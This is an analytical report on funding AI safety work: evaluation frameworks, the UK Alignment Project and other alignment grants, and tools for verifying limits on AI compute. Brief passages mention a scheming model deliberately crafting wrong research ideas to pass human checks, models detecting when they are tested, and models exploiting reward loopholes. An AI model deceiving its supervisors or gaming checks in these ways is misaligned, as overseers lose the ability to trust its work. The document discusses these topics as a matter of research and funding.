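If everyone tests models with the same software, they can all make the same mistake. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and two of them did significantly better in Vivaria. One of these, OpenAI's o3, had an estimated time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. The difference nearly vanished with the larger set of tasks, so it should not worry most users, but METR could detect it only because it had two frameworks.

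A fault that makes a dangerous model look safe would be far more serious. Two institutes that use the same software are likely to miss the same fault. But shared software also has more people looking for faults. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the center found and repaired several in Harbor, a rival to Inspect. Still, for decisions as important as whether to release a model, it is worth paying for a second run in a different framework.

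Measurement tools can also help developers make models more powerful, which is a form of capability spillover. Epoch AI acknowledges many of its projects may do this. Companies have improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and the model can learn from the result. A hard task with an automatic scorer is therefore useful for training as well as testing.

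This objection is weak against Inspect, because large developers can build their own frameworks and the free one mostly helps outsiders. It is stronger against publishing hundreds of difficult coding tasks with their scorers. Before paying for such a release, a funder should ask whether it would mind every developer training on the tasks. If so, it can pay an independent evaluator to keep the tasks private and publish only the scores.

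## Pooled grants for alignment research

Tests can reveal that a model deceives people, but researchers still have to work out how to train one that doesn't. A common fund seems well suited to this work because a breakthrough is a best-shot good, every developer can use it once it is published, and nobody knows in advance which team will make it. The main attempt at such a fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million.

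By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its 16 backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as charities, investors, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

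### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The institute's *How to apply* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which the institute's specialists judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then spent three to four weeks improving its plan and budget with one of these specialists, called a research sponsor. A separate panel assessed the finished proposals, so that sponsors did not judge projects they had helped to write, and a selection board made the final decision.

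More than 800 teams applied, 101 made the shortlist and 60 received funding, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing power and regular advice from an alignment researcher. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the cloud computing credits totalled up to £5 million. Companies could receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

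The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains the fund's terms. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on agreed milestones. This is still push funding, because the team is paid whether or not its idea works. But the team has to pay its staff before the money arrives, which is much harder for two independent researchers than for a university. Recipients own what they invent, and the fund gets a free licence to use it. Limits on publication vary from case to case, and recipients backed by venture capital may have commercial secrets to protect. Some of the results may therefore be club goods or private goods.

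The projects vary widely:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which could make models easier to predict.
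- A team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen is studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Its grant pays five full-time researchers for two years.

The Stanford project shows how hard it can be to avoid capability spillover. In one half of the project, the team tries to steer training towards better-behaved models, which is the safety case for the grant. In the other half, the team will examine whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, and any developer would want both for commercial reasons.

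It is too early to judge the fund by its research. Most projects were expected to last between six months and two years, so many will not finish until 2027 or 2028.

### No second round in 2026

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it promised a second round that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, its *The Alignment Project* page said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

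A shortage of staff is one possible reason. If each of the 101 shortlisted teams took three days of a sponsor's time, the first round used 303 working days within about four weeks, equivalent to 15 specialists working full-time. Several members of the team that ran the fund have since left, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he left for family reasons and does not mention the second round, so any link between the departures and that round is a guess. But a fund that gives this much help needs experts as well as money, and research organisations want to hire the same experts.

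The gap also matters to rejected applicants. The fund invited them to revise their proposals and reapply, but gave them no individual feedback. A shortlisted team that narrowly missed out now has a polished proposal but no open round to submit it to.

### Other ways to fund the same work

Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set up an earlier fund with several philanthropists in late 2023, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes in *AI Safety Fund*. The fund has raised just over $10 million, some of which remains, and has made two rounds of grants. The second-round grants, announced in December 2025, were chosen from over 100 proposals.

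The AI Safety Fund's first grants were only for research on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That rule makes it simple for researchers to get access to the models, but it excludes research on dangers that appear before a model's release. The Meridian Institute (unrelated to Meridian Labs) ran the fund at first. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum, an association of the companies whose products the grantees study, has run the fund directly since then.

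A donor can also give everything to one team. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others from the institute had founded a month earlier with researchers from Timaeus, a small alignment group. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The two sides agreed on the grant within six weeks of first talking. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

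Companies can give credits for their own services instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they introduce researchers to its product. Researchers cannot use them to pay salaries, so they mostly help teams that already have money for staff.

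| Scheme | Size | Recipients | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | 60 projects | UK AI Security Institute |
| AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million | Two groups of grantees | Frontier Model Forum |
| Grant to Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | One nonprofit | Coefficient Giving |
| Tinker credits | Up to $50,000 each | Projects on open-weight models | Thinking Machines Lab |

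### One large team or sixty small ones

Coefficient Giving's grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, so it matters a lot whether one large team is better than many small ones. Resolution argues that partial successes in different fields can complete each other. In debate, one of its research areas, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right. Game theorists may show that honest play is the best strategy, but this is useless if training never gets the models to play it. Learning theorists might be able to say whether it would. If separate organisations share ideas only every six months and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in three years, they will have about six chances to learn from each other.

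Resolution also points out that no theory-focused nonprofit has yet changed how developers train their most capable models. This suggests that adoption, in the value-per-dollar formula, may be low for theoretical work. A proof prevents no harm if it does not apply to real systems, and a large organisation can hire engineers to test whether it does.

Sixty teams, on the other hand, are less likely to all make the same mistake. If each had a 2% chance of an important result and they failed for unrelated reasons, there would be a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Resolution tries to keep some of this variety by letting several research directors choose their own topics and staff. But they all report to Irving, and one donor pays for everything. Irving's old team also chose the Alignment Project's priorities, so even together, the two schemes may overlook some of the same ideas.

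### What the ratio leaves out

Tom Quinn asks in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* whether investment in safety can keep pace with the industry's growth. A common yardstick is capital spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, which totals hundreds of billions of dollars a year across the largest technology companies. The Alignment Project's entire fund is about 0.01% of $300 billion in capital spending, and the grant to Resolution is about 0.05%.

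Total spending on safety is harder to estimate because it depends on what counts. The first three schemes in the table total about $206 million over several years. A broader total would add government institutes and developers' own research, which could easily exceed that amount. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests heavily in such research but gives no amount. Including filters that stop a chatbot from insulting customers would raise the total further without adding any work on alignment.

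As in Jones's model, how much to spend depends on how much risk the money removes, which even an exact ratio would not show. Suppose the next $10 million of alignment research would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.02 percentage points. That reduction is worth $20 million, so the research should be funded whether developers spend $100 billion on data centres or $500 billion. If the reduction were only 0.005 points, it would be worth $5 million, and the research would not be worth funding however small the ratio was. The ratio also compares unlike things, because data centres have to serve millions of customers, while a method that one small team discovers can protect everyone.

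Capital spending matters indirectly because larger data centres let developers train more capable models, which may make a disaster more likely and full-scale safety experiments more expensive. A fast-growing ratio is therefore a reason to re-estimate the value of extra research.

### Why would OpenAI pay for other people's research?

OpenAI could have used the fund's published results without paying. Its gift of £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects of average cost, and the other backers would have funded the rest without it. The free-rider problem therefore implies that a company would give only if those 12 projects, or the act of giving, benefited it.

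OpenAI's stated reason is that outsiders are better placed to do some of the work. Developers have an advantage in research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but less of one in theory. OpenAI also wants other people to work on different approaches in case today's dominant methods stop working. This is an argument for having a second team whose failures are unrelated to the first's. The company's own researchers may also find it hard to pursue such ideas. Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, writes that habit, comparative advantage and groupthink keep developers' safety teams within a narrow range of strategies.

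Contributors likely have other motives too, since they earn goodwill with the British government and get to know researchers they may later want to hire. For a company of OpenAI's size, $7.5 million is a low price for either.

The gift could also replace work the company would have done itself. OpenAI says it will continue its own research, but outsiders cannot check this without a figure for its research budget. If every pound given to the fund took 50p from internal research, the gift would add only £2.8 million to the total. It might still be useful, because an economist at Yale will probably study questions that OpenAI's staff would not. A funder that wants to rule out replacement could ask companies to publish how many people they employ on alignment research each year.

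### Does the money compromise the research?

OpenAI states that its funding "does not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". The timing supports this, since the fund had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI joined, and the ELLIS Institute announced its grant ten days before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. The extra money let the fund support more of the projects on its list.

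The fund's rules are less strict than that statement, since they let each funder review and score full applications by its own criteria. One of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch. The UK AI Security Institute says its advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. None of this shows that OpenAI influenced a decision, and Kolter was an adviser before the company gave anything. But OpenAI's promise covers only OpenAI, so a rule barring every corporate backer from scoring applications would be better.

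Press criticism has been mild. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the gifts under a headline about "questions over digital sovereignty", the worry that a country will depend too much on foreign technology companies.

METR refuses developers' money, which suits an organisation that judges their models, but the same rule would be too strict for most alignment research. A mathematician's proof is valid whoever paid for it, and other teams can repeat an experiment if the code is public. The greater danger is that funding influences which questions researchers choose. A researcher who hopes for another grant or a job from OpenAI may avoid a project that could show the company's main safety method will fail.

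Resolution's founders chose not to join a developer partly for this reason. They hope to find methods that work, but if they find only obstacles, they want to publish those. "We might need to yell", they write, and that is easier from outside. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that some researchers inside the companies also say commercial pressure is outweighing safety.

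### Is money or talent the limit?

The Alignment Project's first round suggests money was scarce. Its original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects of average size, so nearly half of the 60 funded projects probably depended on later contributions. Another 41 teams reached the shortlist and got nothing. Funding them at the average grant would have cost about £18 million. Some of their proposals may have deserved rejection, since a proposal had to pass all five criteria. If the institute published the panel's scores without names, donors could see how good the best rejected projects were.

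Experienced people also appear to be scarce. Resolution says that a shortage of researchers able to help found new organisations is limiting how much of the available money can be used, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. Coefficient Giving apparently took the risk seriously, since it made part of the grant depend on hiring.

Higher pay helps less than it seems to, because some of the people it attracts may already work on alignment. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it does not match the shares that employees of frontier developers receive. Suppose it hires ten researchers from small alignment nonprofits and pays each of them $100,000 a year more. It spends an extra $1 million a year and adds nobody to the field, although the ten may achieve more together. If it instead hires ten mathematicians who would otherwise have worked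 on something else, the field gains ten people. To work out a grant's counterfactual effect, a funder therefore has to ask where the staff will come from and what they would have done otherwise.

The Alignment Project has a clear advantage by this test, because many of its recipients are economists, physicists and cognitive scientists who already have university jobs, so a fairly small grant can bring them into alignment research. But neither scheme does much for beginners. Applicants to the fund are unlikely to succeed without evidence of relevant expertise, and its grants do not cover training, though they can pay a doctoral student for part of a degree. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. A donor who believes that talent is the bottleneck could pay for junior posts, which Resolution's founders say the field needs.

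Money alone cannot buy access to the newest models. Developers now withhold some of them from general release for long periods, and may refuse to share them with an outside group that cannot protect them from theft. A team with a £450,000 grant probably cannot afford the necessary security, whereas a large organisation can spread the cost over many projects. Computing power is easier to provide. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, for example, offers researchers free use of 80 A100 chips, an older type of AI processor. That is enough for many experiments on smaller models, but not for training a model close to the frontier.

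### Paying machines to do the research

If AI systems could do alignment research themselves, a donor could buy more of it without hiring many more people. Resolution is betting heavily on this. It wanted to start with $100 million to $150 million and hopes to raise at least ten times as much if the approach works. Its founders are encouraged that, since late 2025, AI agents have become good enough at programming to run experiments, and that frontier models have begun to contribute to mathematics. One example is the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

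But proving a clearly stated theorem is only part of research. Somebody also has to choose which theorems are worth proving and notice when an apparent advance isn't real. Resolution's founders say that models still lack this judgement, which people acquire through years of practice and mentoring. The founders plan to filter the models' work with theory and experiments.

A simple calculation shows why two filters could help. Suppose a model produces 1,000 ideas, 10 of them right, and a test passes 90% of the right ideas and 10% of the wrong ones.

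| | Right ideas | Wrong ideas | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After an experiment | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| After an experiment and a theoretical check | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |

After both tests, people have 18 ideas to examine instead of 1,000. But the last row assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If every wrong idea that passes the experiment also passes the theorist's review, the share of good ideas stays near 8%, and the researchers have to sort through 108 ideas to find nine good ones. Checking then becomes the bottleneck, as it does with flaws in open-source software.

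A scheming model, which deliberately deceives its supervisors, would make matters worse by producing wrong ideas designed to pass both tests. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time even if the models are honest. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, which discusses how mistakes could go unnoticed when a task has no clear test of success.

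Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google researchers, is keeping people more closely involved. It has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, to build a "judge" that helps companies detect when a model is exploiting loopholes. Cases might go to a person when the judge's AI component has low confidence. Sampura plans to compare the judge publicly with AI-only judges and human reviewers, which should show where human time is most useful.

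Even grant recipients disagree about how much this research can achieve. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a member of the team writes that most AI safety work, including the team's own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. The researcher is unsure how much AI will speed up the team's work, and generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the AI race.

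## Tools to verify limits on AI development

Slowing the AI race by agreement would require tools that do not fully exist yet. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter with more than 1,100 signatories, including many employees of frontier developers, asks the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed it.

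The letter asks for the ability to slow AI development later and does not call for a slowdown now. It doesn't specify a tool or an amount of money, so a government could claim to have met the request with anything from a conference to a billion-dollar laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate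 at which they improve their models. The signatures are therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they support any particular way of doing it.

Under any agreement, rival companies or states will need a way to verify that the others are keeping to it. A published verification method is a public good, and its purpose is to make a mutual-restraint good possible.

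### Why a promise is not enough

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down for safety, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Governments are in a similar position. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Signing an agreement does not solve this problem, because each side may gain by secretly breaking it while the other holds back.

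The payoffs from the race between two developers show how much detection would change. Each gets 3 if both are careful and −1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets −4. Suppose the two agree on a limit, and a verification system detects a secret breach with probability d. If it does, the agreement ends and both race, so each gets −1. When one developer keeps the limit, the other can expect 5(1 − d) − d, or 5 − 6d, from breaking it and 3 from keeping it.

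| Chance of detection | Payoff from breaking the limit if the rival keeps it | Payoff from keeping the limit if the rival breaks it | How likely the rival must be to keep the limit before keeping it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | −4 | Never the better choice |
| 20% | 3.8 | −3.4 | Never the better choice |
| 50% | 2 | −2.5 | More than 60% |
| 80% | 0.2 | −1.6 | More than 18% |

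In the example, the race becomes a coordination problem once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. Detection makes cheating less attractive and limits what a careful developer loses when its rival cheats. This requires a credible threat to resume the race, but no fines or sanctions.

This assumes that detection comes early. If the careful developer discovers the breach only after its rival has finished a more powerful model, the rival keeps most of its advantage, so even a high chance of detection deters very little.

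### What there is to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. One is to confirm that a developer has accurately declared how it uses computing power. The other is to confirm that it has no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which excludes most universities and small companies.

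The proposed tools are at very different stages. The ratings in the table come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses 20 mechanisms. The exception is the row on sensors and network taps, which follows Baker and colleagues.

| Tool | What it checks | Readiness | Cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | How much computing each customer does | Usable now | Low, because providers already keep the records |
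| Inspections | What is at a declared site | Usable now | Many staff |
| Chip registry and location checks | Where chips are | Needs engineering but no new research | Under $1 million over several years for location checks by software |
| Training records that others can rerun | Whether a training run was as declared | Needs research | Extra computing, and machines that both sides trust |
| Sensors and network taps | What known chips are doing | Needs research | Owners could add some versions to existing machines |
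| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip performs | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread |

### Counting chips

Inspectors have to know where AI chips are before they can check what the chips do. Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A registry could assign each chip a number at the factory and track it to a data centre.

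The chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. Governments that signed an agreement could do much better, since joining would require owners to declare their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for undeclared sites to be the first part of verification to fail if dangerous models come to need less computing power.

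Software could also confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough.

### Records and inspections

Cloud providers know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they charge for it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to turn this information into a total for each customer:

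computing work = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed used × time × number of chips

A customer that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Providers would report such totals twice a year to the US Commerce Department or to accredited auditors. They would also have to pool their data, since each provider sees only what customers do on its own machines.

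Twice-yearly reports are better suited to a limit on total computing than to a race in which a few months matter. They also leave out data centres that developers run for themselves.

Inspectors could visit large data centres, as arms-control agencies have done with nuclear sites for decades. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to this. The main difficulty is staffing. If 200 large sites each needed a permanent team of ten, at $250,000 a person, inspections would cost $500 million a year. That is more than donors are likely to pay, but under 0.2% of $300 billion in capital spending.

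Baker and colleagues add interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers, neither of which depends on new technology. The value of both measures is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

### Checking a training run without seeing it

An inspector in a data centre can see the machines but not what they are computing. A developer could prove what it had trained by handing over the model and the data, but it wants to keep these from rivals. Ansari describes proposals that would avoid handing them over, which work roughly as follows.

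1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives the verifier a hash of each one, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
3. A set of computers that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals, starting from the saved copies.
4. The computers tell the verifier whether the results agree with the developer's record, and nothing else.

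The verifier can repeat a random sample of the run's intervals instead of the whole run. If the developer misreported 20 of 1,000 intervals, a sample of 50 has a nearly two-thirds chance of including at least one of the 20. Repeating the sample takes 5% of the original computing, so checking a $500 million run would cost about $25 million.

Researchers still have to show that such protocols can be both secure and efficient at the scale of a frontier model, and the computers that both sides would trust do not exist yet. "Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O" addresses an earlier step by proposing a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. The record would serve as raw evidence of the work the chips did, and the two sides would not have to trust the same processor to produce it.

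### Devices on chips

A meter built into each chip would count that chip's operations directly. The materials would cost little, since one design Ansari describes would add less than 1% to the area of Nvidia's H100 chip. Time is a bigger problem, because if chip companies started in late 2026, enough of the world's chips would not have meters until sometime between 2032 and 2034.

Devices outside the chip could be used sooner, because owners would not have to replace their hardware. Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure quantities such as power use, which rises when chips work harder. Neither would be enough alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place.

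Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of detecting a breach, one layer would not deter cheating in the earlier example, but two would detect 51% of breaches and all six would detect 88%. As with a second research team, the gain depends on the layers failing for unrelated reasons. If every layer relied on the same list of data centres, a mistake in the list would weaken all of them.

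### Locks for a rival's weapons

Both sides have to use verification tools, so whoever develops them must share them with a competitor. The United States faced a similar decision about whether to share permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States shared such technology.

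President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. That December John McNaughton, a Defense Department official, described the locks in a public speech. The United States shared the locks' purpose and general principle but kept the detailed designs secret. This was still useful because early locks were fairly simple and Soviet engineers could develop their own.

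When China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, the United States refused. By then American locks were so closely integrated into the warheads that explaining them could have revealed how the warheads worked. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but again withheld its advanced locks. Pakistan also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

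Ding attributes the difference largely to complexity. A state can share a simple safety technology by describing it, but sharing a complex one takes long, close contact between specialists, which requires trust and may expose secrets. On this reasoning, rivals could easily share methods for inspecting data centres or registering chips. A meter inside a chip would be much harder to share, and China might suspect an American one of containing a hidden switch. Network taps and sensors fall in between, because both sides could examine them without learning how the chip works.

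A funder who wants rivals to adopt a tool could therefore pay for an open design, or for a team with engineers from both sides. The work might take longer, but even a better tool won't be adopted if only one side trusts it.

The locks are a less helpful precedent for persuading a rival to accept verification. They protected the Soviet Union against its own officers whether or not the United States had any. A verification tool does little for a state unless its rival accepts one too, and it reveals something about the state's most valuable projects to outsiders.

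### Leaks, surveillance and false confidence

Baker and colleagues accept that verification without safeguards could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest technology that analyses data without exposing it, careful examination of every device, a rule that several parties must approve any penalty, and an exemption for small-scale computing. The exemption is easy to weaken, because a government that already collects records of large projects could lower the threshold and watch far more people.

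The concern about power is strongest where a device can both monitor a chip and switch it off. Ansari thinks many states would find it unacceptable for one country to control such a switch, since that country could use it as leverage in other disputes. Proposals to divide control among several countries exist only in outline. Tools that only monitor are easier to accept, and they are enough in the example above, as long as each side can resume development if the other cheats.

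Overrating a tool can be worse than not having it. Suppose a careful developer believes the tool has an 80% chance of detecting cheating, when the true figure is 20%, and thinks its rival is 50% likely to keep the limit. The careful developer will then keep the limit itself. A rival that knows the true figure gains by cheating, which leaves the careful developer with an average payoff of −3.4, compared with −1 in an open race. Independent experts should therefore test a tool before anyone relies on it in an agreement.

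Power readings could also raise false alarms by wrongly suggesting that a site is training AI. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often this would happen. If a monthly check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest developer would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. An agreement that ended at the first alarm would not last long, so an alarm should lead to an inspection before anyone treats it as proof.

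### After the September summit

The United States and China discussed AI at a summit in September 2026, but the measures they announced fall well short of verification. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel lets each country tell the other about an accident, but not check whether the other is keeping a limit. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the channel has no start date and that the two sides have not defined which incidents it covers or what information they will share.

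More may be politically out of reach for now. Before the summit, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but that does not commit China to anything specific. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggests that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

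The channel could still lay some of the groundwork for verification. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. A verification system would also need companies that report to their government and specialists who know their counterparts on the other side.

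### Paying for tools that nobody may use

A funder has to pay for research years before knowing whether any state will want the result, as the vaccine donors did when they committed money while demand was uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that $300 million would raise the chance that good tools are ready in time by 50 percentage points, and that using them would prevent $100 billion of harm. The spending would break even with only a 0.6% chance that states use them. A funder who thinks a limit on training would prevent much less harm would need a higher chance of use to justify the spending, but pessimism about today's politics is not enough reason to reject the research.

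The chance that verification tools will be used also depends on whether they are ready. Governments may refuse to discuss a limit partly because they could not check it, and an accident could change their minds faster than engineers could develop the tools to check it. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a shock that led rivals to cooperate. Ansari also argues for starting early because verification is easier while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. This concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the most ambitious tools.

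Some of the work has other buyers. Cloud customers want chips that protect their data, and governments that restrict chip exports want to know where the chips went. So p0 is fairly high for chip security and location checks. It is probably lower for computers that two rivals both trust, for methods of checking a training run in secret, and for hiring experts to look for weaknesses in a system that has no customers yet. Baker and colleagues list all of these among the remaining needs. They suggest government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, as possible funders.

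Developers could start working on verification without a treaty. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In a trial, two developers could let a neutral team check a few of their declared training runs. They would learn how much the checks cost, how often they raise false alarms and whether any secrets leak, with much less at stake than if the checks were between two governments.
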